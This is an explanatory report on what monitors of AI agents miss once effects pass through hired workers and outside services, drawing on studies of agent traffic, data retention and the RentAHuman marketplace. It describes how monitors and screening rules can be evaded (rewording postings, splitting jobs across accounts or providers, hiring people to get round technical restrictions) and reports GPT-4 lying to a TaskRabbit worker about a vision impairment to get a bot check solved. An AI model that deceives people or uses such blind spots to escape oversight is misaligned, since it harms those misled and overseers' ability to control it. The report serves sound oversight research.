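# What monitors of AI agents cannot see once effects pass through people and outside services

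## What does a monitor of an AI agent record, and where does the record stop?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with limited human supervision. People and companies use agents to write software, answer email, book travel and buy goods. An agent can also pay a person to do work that software cannot. Monitoring an agent means reading the record of what it did to catch harmful behaviour. That record often includes every word the agent wrote, but much of what an agent causes happens elsewhere, such as on another company's website, in a stranger's inbox, or on a street where a hired worker takes a photograph.

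### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act towards a goal on a user's behalf.

The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category, and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries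 again.

A model on its own produces only output, mostly text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and gives its details. A call to send an email, for example, includes an address, a subject and a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result, which becomes part of the model's input for its next step.

The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is the company that runs the model behind the agent; *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls it the deployer. An outside service is a website, marketplace, mail system or other platform that neither the provider nor the user runs. A transcript is the full record of one agent run. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where the provider keeps it, the messages, the tool calls and their results. A monitor is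 a person or program that reads transcripts or tool calls to find harmful behaviour. It is usually a program, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to keep up with.

### Agents on other people's platforms

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Over the same period, tools that change something outside the model, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of use, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, but a tool can be downloaded without an agent ever calling it.

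Consumer agents followed in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to Mark Zuckerberg's figures in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. In December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as watching apartment listings across several websites and, once the user approves, starting a refund request with a shop.

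Firms that protect websites have measured the same growth in the traffic reaching those sites. DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from browser-driving agents in August and 58.2 million in September, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests reached a login, payment, account-creation, shopping-cart or form page, and about four-fifths of those went to forms. HUMAN Security counted roughly eight times as many agent requests in October as in August, but only 1.9% of October's requests went to checkout and payment pages.

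These figures count page requests and give little information about their outcomes. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, HUMAN classifies each request by the page where it ended up, so a request that reached a checkout page may not have led to an order. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, adds that a site's owner may not know from the analytics tool Clarity's figures whether the agent or a person pressed the button.

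### Output, act and effect

The difference between reaching a checkout page and buying something also matters in tasks other than shopping. An agent's output is what the model writes. The act is what another system does when it receives that output, and the effect is the resulting change in the world. With an email, the output is a tool call containing an address and a message. The act is the delivery of the message, which may fail because the address is wrong or a spam filter blocks it. The effect depends on the reader, who may delete the message or pay an invoice because of it.

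A transcript contains the agent's outputs in full, but its only record of an action is what the outside service reports back, which may be no more than "sent". The effect is usually missing unless somebody writes back. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore warn against judging an agent by whether its tool calls match a correct example, because a matching call does not show that anyone had authorised the action or that the outside world ended up in the state the user wanted.

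Providers run into this limit in their own data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. The researchers could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and they believed that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. They estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Their example is an email to a customer, whose effect depends entirely on the person who reads it. The estimate also relies on Claude's own judgement of how each action looked from the tool call and its context. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and all of it predates the consumer agents of the autumn, so the irreversible share may be higher now.

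### Which party sees what

Chan and colleagues describe who can see which parts of an agent's activity. The provider generally has access to all of the agent's outputs and, in principle, to all of its inputs, whether they come from the user, an outside service or another agent, because everything passes through the system it runs. An outside service receives only the outputs that concern it. An airline's booking site, for instance, receives a request for a ticket but not the conversation in which the user explained the trip. Chan and colleagues propose making more of this activity visible through activity logs and through identifiers that show others an agent is involved.

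The people an agent affects have the narrowest view, because they see only what reaches them, such as a phone call, a message or a charge on a card. Zhu and Cai describe an agent as a system *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* the harness (the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and limits), *E* the environment it acts in and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They leave affected people out of *U* because someone can suffer the consequences of an agent's work without having delegated anything or operated the system.

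Suppose a company that publishes a directory of local shops asks an agent to check whether a hardware shop is still trading. The agent cannot visit the shop, so it posts a job on an online marketplace for small tasks, offering $15 to anyone who will photograph the shopfront, phone the owner to ask about opening hours, and send back the picture with a short note. The marketplace returns a job number. A worker accepts the job, goes to the shop, takes the photograph and calls the owner from her own phone. She uploads the picture with the note "Open, closes at six". The agent reads the note, releases the payment and tells the company that the shop is trading.

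| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The user's request, the agent's reasoning where kept, the job text, the marketplace's replies, the photograph and the note | The visit and the phone call; probably the worker's name |
| Marketplace | The job text, the accounts of the poster and the worker, the payment, the times, the upload | The user's request to the agent; the phone call |
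| Worker | The job text, her memory of the visit and the call, any pictures she did not upload | Who wanted the information and why; perhaps the fact that an agent posted the job |
| Phone company | The two numbers, the time and length of the call | The conversation; any sign of a job or an agent |
| Shop owner | The caller's number, his memory of the call, what he did afterwards | The job, the marketplace, the agent and the user |
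| Nobody | A recording of the call, unless the worker or the owner made one; a single record that connects the call to the agent's run | |

Suppose instead that the worker is in a hurry and tells the owner that she is calling from the city council and that he will be fined if he does not answer. He gives her the hours, and she uploads the same photograph and note. The transcript is identical to the one in the first case. An observability gap is a difference in the world that does not change the record a monitor reads, so reading the record more carefully will not close it.

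The example also shows why attribution, which means establishing which agent produced an effect, who ran it and for whom, is hard. The task passed from the agent to the marketplace, then to the worker, then to the owner, and each party knows little beyond whom it dealt with directly. If the owner wants to complain, he has only a phone number to start from. To trace the task back to the agent, somebody must find the worker, learn from her which job she was doing, persuade the marketplace to say which account posted it, and ask the provider to find the run. Any of them may refuse, or may have deleted the record by then.

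### When the provider holds less than the full transcript

The table assumes that the provider can follow the whole run and keeps a copy. Neither is certain.

Many businesses build their own agents and send requests to the provider's model through an API, an interface for other companies' software. Anthropic has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions, so it studies such traffic one tool call at a time. It can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own programming product. If the directory company's agent drafted the job in one request and examined the photograph in an independent one, the provider might see two unrelated, routine tasks. A person at the company might also check every job before it goes out, and the provider would not see that.

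Retention varies by provider, model and contract. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, though it can exempt approved customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company promises eligible API customers that it will keep neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, but excludes the company's Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, which require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years. The company that trained the model may not hold the record. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude, and under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it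 stores the retained inputs and outputs itself and does not share them with the model's maker.

Businesses have good reasons to want this, since their prompts may contain medical records or unpublished research. Monitoring is still possible without a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping a history of the chat. But such a monitor has to detect the problem as the text passes through, because there will be no record to check if a complaint arrives later.

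### Delayed and diffuse effects

Complaints often arrive later. A delayed effect is one that appears after the agent's run has ended. In the shopfront example, the run is over on the afternoon the note comes in. Suppose the owner, alarmed by the call about a fine, stops answering unknown numbers and discovers two months later that he has lost several large orders. Under a 30-day limit, the provider has probably deleted the transcript by then. Chan and colleagues add that a user may start a second agent with the first one's inputs and memory, and an investigator would then need both agents' logs to understand what happened. They conclude that logs may have to outlast the agent by a significant time, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep nothing.

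A diffuse effect is hard to see in any single case and shows up mainly across many. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent with the standing goal of hiring the people who will contribute most to a company. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and then assesses the performance of those it hired. A bias against some group of applicants could be very hard to spot in one firm's records, where each rejection has a plausible reason, and might become clear only when someone compares hiring across many firms. By then the bias could be years old, which would make the effect delayed as well as diffuse.

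The hardware shop could suffer in the same way without anyone behaving badly. One polite call about opening hours is no trouble, but if agents at two hundred companies each pay a worker to call in the same week, the owner cannot run his shop, even though each transcript contains a reasonable request. Stein describes the same pattern on a larger scale, with agents flooding government websites or emergency phone lines designed for human use, though he considers such risks mostly theoretical so far.

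Providers have begun to look across cases. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, whereas its safety checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. It previewed a system, then in testing with early customers, in which software compares related interactions and tells OpenAI's staff the category and severity of a problem without showing them the content. Such a system might notice two hundred similar jobs if they all went through OpenAI and the software treated them as related. If the companies used several providers, each provider would hold only its own portion of the records. Only the shop owner, who has no transcripts, knows how often the phone rang.

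## How much can be judged from the transcript alone?

The two versions of the shopfront errand, one with a lie to the owner and one without, left identical transcripts. Let *w* be one complete course of events, including everything outside the provider's systems, and let *T*(*w*) be the transcript it leaves. An observability gap exists between two courses of events, *w* and *w′*, when they differ in something that matters, such as whether anyone came to harm, but *T*(*w*) = *T*(*w′*). A monitor that reads only transcripts receives the same input in both cases, so it must flag both or clear both. A more capable model may judge transcripts better, but it still can't tell such cases apart.

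Real transcripts vary by chance. A worker might write "closes at six" one day and "open till 6" the next, so the general definition compares probabilities. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, call two worlds observationally equivalent if everything an agent may look up returns results with the same probabilities in both. They prove that any agent is then equally likely to act in either world before it asks the user a question. If the worlds are only nearly alike, the agent's probabilities of acting differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two worlds give to any set of transcripts. The same limit applies to a monitor, because the transcripts it flags are also a set. If the distance between harmful and harmless runs is 0.05, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs also flags at least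 85% of the harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on tasks such as cancelling a passenger's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search returned one reservation but gave the total as two, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second and never cancelled. If it returned one reservation with no sign of another, the same models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Better search results helped. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the search listed the wrong customer first. The researchers then made the search ask for the user's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents completed almost as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode, and a truthful user could no longer end up in the wrong account.

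Control theory, the engineering of steering machines and processes, has a related concept called observability. A system is observable if someone who sees only its outputs can work out its internal state. With counters at both ends of a road tunnel that started empty, an operator can work out how many cars are inside, but no calculation from the counts can show whether one car has overtaken another. Software companies use "observability" more loosely to mean having good logs, but a system can have excellent logs and still be unobservable in the engineers' sense. An operator rarely needs the whole state, though. The tunnel's manager may care only about the number of cars, and a monitor of shopfront errands needs to determine whether anyone was harmed, not which bus the worker took.

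Asking the agent does not help either. Kolt analyses agents through the economics of delegation, where a central difficulty is that the party doing the work knows more than the party who assigned it. But in the shopfront case the agent has read the same note as the monitor and knows no more about the visit, so even an honest agent would report that all went well.

### What complaints and silence add

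Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider's agents hire workers for 10,000 errands to photograph shopfronts, and that the worker trespasses in 200 of them (2%), perhaps by climbing a gate to get a better picture. If the photograph looks the same either way, it carries no information about trespass, and the best estimate for any single errand stays at 2%.

Photographs are a common form of proof. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, a marketplace publicised as a place for AI agents to hire people. Of the listings, 48.5% involved action in the physical world and 37.1% called for a photo. Only 10.7% called for proof of location, and even that would probably not show which side of the gate the worker stood on.

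Suppose a complaint reaches the agent in 30% of the errands with a trespass and in 1% of the others, from owners who were merely annoyed. That makes 60 complaints about trespass and 98 about something else. A complaint raises the estimated probability of a trespass from 2% to 60 out of 158, or about 38%, while silence lowers it only to 140 out of 9,842, or about 1.4%. In terms of odds, a complaint multiplies them by 30 and silence multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. A provider that hears nothing has therefore learned very little, and 140 of the 200 trespasses are among the errands that drew no complaint.

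The calculation also needs the 2%, the 30% and the 1%, which can't be worked out from any number of transcripts. Estimating them would require contacting a random sample of shops, including shops that never complained. A sample of 500 errands would contain about ten trespasses, enough for a rough figure.

Transcripts of ordinary chats can also omit later effects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot from December 2025. It looked for evidence within each conversation, such as a later message expressing regret, that the exchange had distorted a user's view of reality or led the user to act against their own values. It found signs of the first in 0.048% of conversations and of the second in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following the advice may never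 return to the chat to mention it.

### What providers could not observe in their own studies

Because of this limit, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm. Studies of agents have also had to use substitutes for direct measures of outcomes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers state that they "do not observe users' real-world outcomes", so they had a model read each transcript and judge whether the user had succeeded. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or saved code changes.

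The success rate depends heavily on the measure used. Among users whom the model rated as novices at their task, 77% of sessions reached at least partial success but only 15% reached verified success, partly because the stricter measure excludes partial successes. Even a verified success does not show whether anyone used the code afterwards. Programming is also a favourable case, because a test can run inside the session and leave its result in the transcript, whereas a visit to a shop leaves no such record there.

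Missing context can make an estimate too high or too low. In its February study of tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. The true share with human involvement could be higher, because customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. But a manual check found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of involvement an upper bound, which is correct only if unseen review is rare.

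### Three kinds of gap

Which remedy can help depends on whether a record of the missing fact exists and who holds it.

Sometimes the provider has the record, but nobody has looked at it. The worker's photograph might include a "private" sign in one corner while the monitor reads only text. A better monitor or a human reviewer can find what was missed if the file still exists, but privacy rules limit such review. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the data behind their February study by hand, and their software left out any group of tasks that too few customers shared. A rare, harmful use could therefore be in the stored data but not in the results.

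Keeping a log is also easier than arranging for someone to act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring or activity traces, four clearly showed an independent check of the agent's work, and one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. The audit selected sources with plenty of technical detail and could count only what was public, so companies may have controls that they do not describe.

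In other cases, someone else has the record. The marketplace knows which account accepted the job, and a neighbour's camera may have filmed the worker at the gate. The provider has no data on these points, and it is easy to misread that absence as a sign that nothing went wrong. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), a study of shopping advice, avoids this kind of mistake by describing purchase outcomes, which a shop would know, as "missing rather than measured as negative".

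Agent identifiers, joined logs and reports from platforms are all attempts to reach records of this kind, and they all need something that both sides' records contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a log that separately records when a tool call is sent, the acknowledgement, the returned data and an identifier for the external effect. In its example, an agent creates a support ticket, but the system fails to save the result. A transcript rebuilt after a restart might omit the call. If the log preserves the ticket number, somebody can ask the other company what happened to the ticket, just as the job number in the shopfront example can be used to find the marketplace's records.

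Even an extensive outside log may not be enough without a shared identifier. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode in which agents coordinated on a third-party wiki without anyone intending it. The wiki's log contains many requests, but it cannot reliably show which agent received which content. The same difficulty arises when several agents share one task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that their planning is spread over many separate contexts, so no single log holds all the reasoning behind a decision.

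Finally, an event may leave no record at all, as with the worker's phone call to the owner, so joining logs cannot recover it. Somebody has to create a record, either by asking the worker to document more during the errand or by asking the owner afterwards what happened. More documentation intrudes on the worker and perhaps on the owner, and memories fade. Recorded events can also lose their records, for instance once the marketplace erases the job and the neighbour's camera overwrites its footage.

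### Stopping a request before it has any effect

The best argument for relying on transcripts is that a request passes through the provider's system before anyone outside acts on it. If the monitor had already refused every harmful job, the provider would have less need to know what happened at the shop. Checking requests at this stage also fits Shi and DiFranzo's view that checks should come before steps that are hard to reverse, since a check after a payment or a sent message is too late.

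Judging a request in advance works well when its text makes the purpose plain. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 RentAHuman postings in February 2026. Some sought help with account fraud, impersonation or getting past login checks. Seven simple text-screening rules flagged 52 postings, or 17.2%, with one false positive. A provider could apply similar rules to an agent's job text before the agent posts it. However, the result somewhat overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same postings by hand. Anyone who knew the rules could also reword a posting to avoid them.

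Judging requests in advance is much less reliable when harmless requests add up to a harmful plan. A photograph of a shop's back door, its closing time and the dates of the owner's holiday are each innocent, but together they would help a burglar. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result nobody would have permitted. A monitor that reads the whole run may notice the pattern, but it has little chance if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or providers. Workers who each receive one piece of the job have no better chance of noticing.

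A user can also supply false context. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, users added the sentence "There is only one" to requests that matched two records. Older models then acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%, although the search result listed a total of two. The newest models are better at checking claims when they can, and in a related test they never acted on a user's claim that a record was empty when the record showed otherwise. But often the available information doesn't contradict the user. Suppose the user claims to be the shop's landlord and tells the agent that the worker may use the side gate. Without access to ownership records, the monitor can't tell a real landlord from an impostor. It could refuse all such requests, but if 2% of the people making this claim were impostors, it would turn away 49 real landlords for each impostor it stopped. Zhao and colleagues prove that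 whenever two situations look identical in the transcript, any added check that reads only the transcript reduces action equally in both. To tell them apart, the monitor needs a new source of information, such as a property register.

Harm is hardest to judge from the transcript when it depends on a choice somebody makes later. When the directory company asked for a photograph, nobody had decided to trespass or to lie to the owner, so the request contained no bad intention. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured the same limit with pairs of tasks that differed in one decisive fact. Until that fact appeared in the record, monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

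A monitor can still recognise that a type of errand carries some risk and change the instructions. It might require every job text to tell workers to stay on the public pavement and say truthfully why they are calling. That could cut the invented 2% to 1% or make no difference. The transcripts would look the same either way, so the provider would have to ask the shops to find out which.

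## What goes unseen when an agent hires a person?

The shopfront errand is fictional, but an agent could post one much like it today. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. Its home page lists inspecting a storefront as a possible task. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes an earlier case, in which a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit asked the model during a test whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, so the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

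### From posting to payment

An agent can reach the RentAHuman marketplace through its API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, agents can use these routes to search for people, post jobs, message applicants, book workers and put payments into escrow, where the marketplace holds the money until the customer approves the work. Each of these steps is a tool call, so the provider's transcript can contain them all. But the customer may take over at any point. For example, RentAHuman lets customers pick the worker themselves or leave the match to an agent, and the provider receives no record of what a customer does in an ordinary browser.

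The job posting leaves the fullest record. Both the provider and the marketplace have its text, and the marketplace also records the price and the number of workers wanted. The marketplace then records who applied and who got the job. The provider has any profiles the agent looked up and, if it keeps the model's reasoning, the reason for the choice. Both companies also have copies of any further instructions the agent sends through the marketplace's messages.

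Neither company records the work. The worker's phone may keep a call log and a location history, but only she can hand those over. After she uploads her proof, the agent or the customer approves the work, and the marketplace and a payment firm record how much money moved, when, and between which accounts. The payment shows that somebody accepted the proof, but not how the worker obtained it.

### What the postings show

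Anyone can read the postings, so researchers know more about them than about any later step. On February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the site opened, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings. They could tell how each one had arrived because the marketplace's servers gave account identifiers a different prefix for each login method. Programmatic channels produced 99 postings (32.7%), 47 through MCP connections and 52 through API keys. The other 204 came through the website.

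The share of automated postings could be higher, since software can also operate a browser. But a programmatic posting doesn't show that an agent decided to hire anyone. A person might run a simple script with an API key, or approve each job before the agent posts it. The timing does suggest automation, as about 42% of consecutive programmatic postings came less than a minute apart, against 17% on the website. One MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing each job between postings, though a person could have written the whole batch beforehand. The evidence that agents hired people on their own initiative is only suggestive. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven programming and design jobs, which looks like a coding assistant outsourcing parts of its work, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

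Workers had no reliable way to notice any of this. The marketplace labels each posting by type of customer, and 300 of the 303 postings were labelled "human", including, by the researchers' count, all 99 programmatic ones. On May 31, YeckehZaare found 676 task listings labelled human, 72 labelled agent or bot, and 31 labelled "other". The February figure for automated hiring, about a third of postings, is based on how postings arrived, while the May figure, about a tenth, is based on labels, so the two don't show that automated hiring fell. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, and that the site can tell humans from agents because users identify themselves. To avoid relying on the customer's word, a worker would need an identifier that someone else can verify.

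A job can also seem to come from an AI when it was a person's idea. In October, a person earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site, came up with the job.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse. Two coders independently read every posting and judged whether it was relevant to security. The paper reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then sorted the suspicious postings into six classes.

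| Class of abuse | Postings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk and other credential fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonating someone in professional life | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Inflating social media followings | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Exploiting referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The $25 median price that the paper gives for abuse is the median for all postings, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Most of the abusive jobs paid less. A single posting can also hire many people, and the 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total. One social media campaign had 500 places at $1 each. The agent's transcript might contain a single tool call for such a campaign, after which up to 500 people could act outside the transcript.

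Reconnaissance is the largest class and the hardest to interpret. Seven of its 12 postings were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours, which is nearly the same task as the shopfront errand. Another was for bringing a man a cold drink at the door of a venue in Barcelona, and another was for tracking down a named person in San Francisco and making contact face to face. These jobs carry very different risks, but they all involve finding or checking something in the physical world for a customer whose reasons are not in the posting. If the coders had seen the shopfront job, they would probably have put it in this class too.

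The seven screening rules flagged 52 postings, with one false positive, and mostly picked up fairly crude signs. The rule for jobs with many places at a low price produced 35 flags, and the rule for contact or payment outside the marketplace produced 18; some postings broke several rules. Such rules are inexpensive to run, but the marketplace did not appear to run any, and postings that asked for up to 100 new accounts stayed online throughout. A fair test of the rules would need new postings, because the rules also affected the labels: two postings that one coder had considered borderline became confirmed cases after a rule flagged them.

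Some of the paper's totals disagree. The six classes add up to 35 postings, but the screening test counts 51 cases of abuse, so at least 16 have no class. The coders disagreed on 24 of the 303 postings, which limits kappa to about 0.84 at most and would make it roughly 0.7 if one posting in six was abusive. The paper gives the number of job applications as both 50,953 and 29,953, and it describes a programmatic account labeled "other" despite counting every programmatic posting as "human". The count of 99 is fairly solid because it uses identifiers that the server assigned. The abuse figures are better evidence that several kinds of abuse were present than of how common they were. More than half of the postings also date from the site's first week, when novelty probably attracted unusual customers.

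### Private messages

A posting may not contain the real instructions. Eighteen of the February postings moved contact or payment off the marketplace, for instance to WhatsApp or Telegram, and the coders judged all 18 abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar could not read private messages between customers and workers, so they do not know what followed.

Who can still read the conversation depends on who continues it. If the agent continues it through the messaging app, its messages are still tool calls, which the provider can read but the marketplace can't. If the customer messages the worker directly, neither can read the messages. In the shopfront errand, the customer might write to the worker, "If he won't tell you, say you're from the council." The lie would then be the customer's idea, and the transcript would still contain only a polite request for opening hours.

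This limits what screening can achieve, because a customer with bad intentions can post a bland listing and explain the rest privately later. A marketplace could forbid private contact, but a worker meeting someone at a busy station has a good reason to exchange phone numbers, and the marketplace would have trouble enforcing the ban once she has.

### Work that happens offline

Companies often control an agent by restricting its software, such as by blocking certain websites or withholding passwords. These restrictions don't bind a person whom the agent hires. If a provider stops its agent from opening accounts on a website, the agent may still be able to pay someone $13 to open one. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent can also pay for physical presence, access that depends on someone's identity, or social influence, all of which lie outside the technical limits on the agent. They warn that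 paid human action could become an unmonitored way for agents to gain capabilities.

It is unclear how much of the work is physical. In February, 91.7% of postings allowed remote work, while nearly half of those in YeckehZaare's May snapshot involved physical action. The February figure comes from the marketplace's own data and the May figure from coders who read each listing, so the difference may not reflect a change in the jobs.

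The jobs agents post may be more physical than those humans post. In May, 75.0% of the listings labelled agent or bot involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. Only two of the 72 agent-or-bot listings (2.8%) asked for proof of the worker's location, compared with 11.7% of the human ones. If these differences are real, agents are commissioning the kind of work that leaves the least record in a transcript, and rarely asking for evidence that the worker was there. But YeckehZaare does not treat any single difference as confirmed. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, nobody could verify the labels, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, which is physical almost by definition.

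### Proof that the worker supplies

After the work, the customer relies on evidence selected by the worker, who decides where to point the camera, which pictures to upload, and what to leave out of the note. RentAHuman tells customers to check the result by reviewing this evidence and confirming that the worker did the job exactly as requested before they release the payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes work that a program can check automatically, such as a mathematical proof, from work that is hard to verify, which calls for a trusted worker or expensive oversight. The shopfront errand mixes the two, since the photograph is reasonable evidence that the shop exists, but only trust or oversight can establish how the worker treated the owner.

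Customers can demand more proof. In YeckehZaare's snapshot, 26.6% of listings asked for video, 30.9% for something that identified the worker, and 19.4% for work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Another 13.1% asked for no specific proof, or for little more than a message that the job was done. A video of the whole shopfront visit would show whether the worker climbed a gate, but it would also record the shop's owner and shoppers, who never agreed to take part.

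The proof may also bypass the marketplace. Mehta and Deshkumar found 33 postings with links to outside addresses. The library calls were part of an automated system in which workers sent the customer's own software the number they had dialled, the time of the call and the opening hours. The marketplace has a record of advertising the phone call, but it may never receive the opening hours. The provider receives them only if the software passes them to a model.

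Even the marketplace's record of who did the work can be wrong. In February, 37 postings had the status "completed", but 35 of them showed no places filled. A small test may help explain this. To find out what the process is like for a worker, one of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, and submitted a screenshot. The customer got what the posting asked for but never accepted the application or paid, so the marketplace's record showed only another unsuccessful applicant.

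Mehta and Deshkumar believe that customers use this trick systematically. One test can't establish that, and some customers may have closed jobs they no longer needed. Either way, the gap makes complaints harder to investigate, because the marketplace might find no worker assigned to the job and dozens of applicants, any of whom could have done the work.

### Jobs in several pieces

A worker may do exactly what a job posting says without knowing what the work is for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes a hypothetical customer who wants to learn someone's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to report when someone leaves a certain building, a second to photograph another address, and a third to check which car is parked at yet another. Each job looks ordinary, no worker has to follow anybody, and only the agent and its user combine the answers.

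The provider can notice the pattern only if the user keeps the requests together. The marketplace can also look for it by comparing jobs from the same account, even when the customer changes the display name. One MCP account in the February data used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", but its identifier stayed the same. Workers see only the display name and have no way to connect one job with another.

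Many workers will take a job without knowing its purpose. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that asked someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. It offered €9 and gave no reason, and someone did it. The customer may have been an artist, a joker or a company collecting footage. The marketplace could require customers to state a purpose, but it couldn't easily check the answer, and dishonest customers would lie. Workers can't fill this gap by reporting suspicious jobs if each worker's part looks harmless.

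### How much hiring takes place

This matters more if agents hire many people, and so far the number of profiles gives an inflated impression of how many they hire. RentAHuman had about 392,000 registrations on February 11, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). It now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, which doesn't give the number of completed jobs. Creating a profile takes little effort, and Teletica, citing Gizmodo, reports that only a fraction of the early users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to receive money.

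The available figures suggest that few people were hired. Workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places in the February data, or 2.4%, though another passage in the same paper puts the rate at 0.8%. A reporter who tried RentAHuman that month apparently earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). By the end of May, customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 task listings that YeckehZaare examined. Rival sites had even fewer listings. YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, and a second check in August found four, all on GoHireHumans.

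Many of the jobs were also some form of publicity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and calls the platform probably just a gimmick. In October, Pérez Colomé still listed marketing campaigns among the most common assignments. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company describes more practical uses, including photographs taken inside shops, recordings of household chores for training robots, and an AI-managed laundromat. The startup is describing itself and doesn't give the number of such jobs, but none of these uses is implausible.

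Established freelance sites may matter more, because they already have customers with money to spend. Hayden Brown, the chief executive of Upwork, said in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that clients' agents were trying to open accounts and post jobs there. The volume was small, and Brown said the agents were "not very good at it" because they did not understand the work well enough to describe it. That was in March, half a year before Meta launched Muse, and models have improved a great deal since. Upwork can also count only the agents it recognises, and an agent that posts a clear job from its user's existing account might look like any other client.

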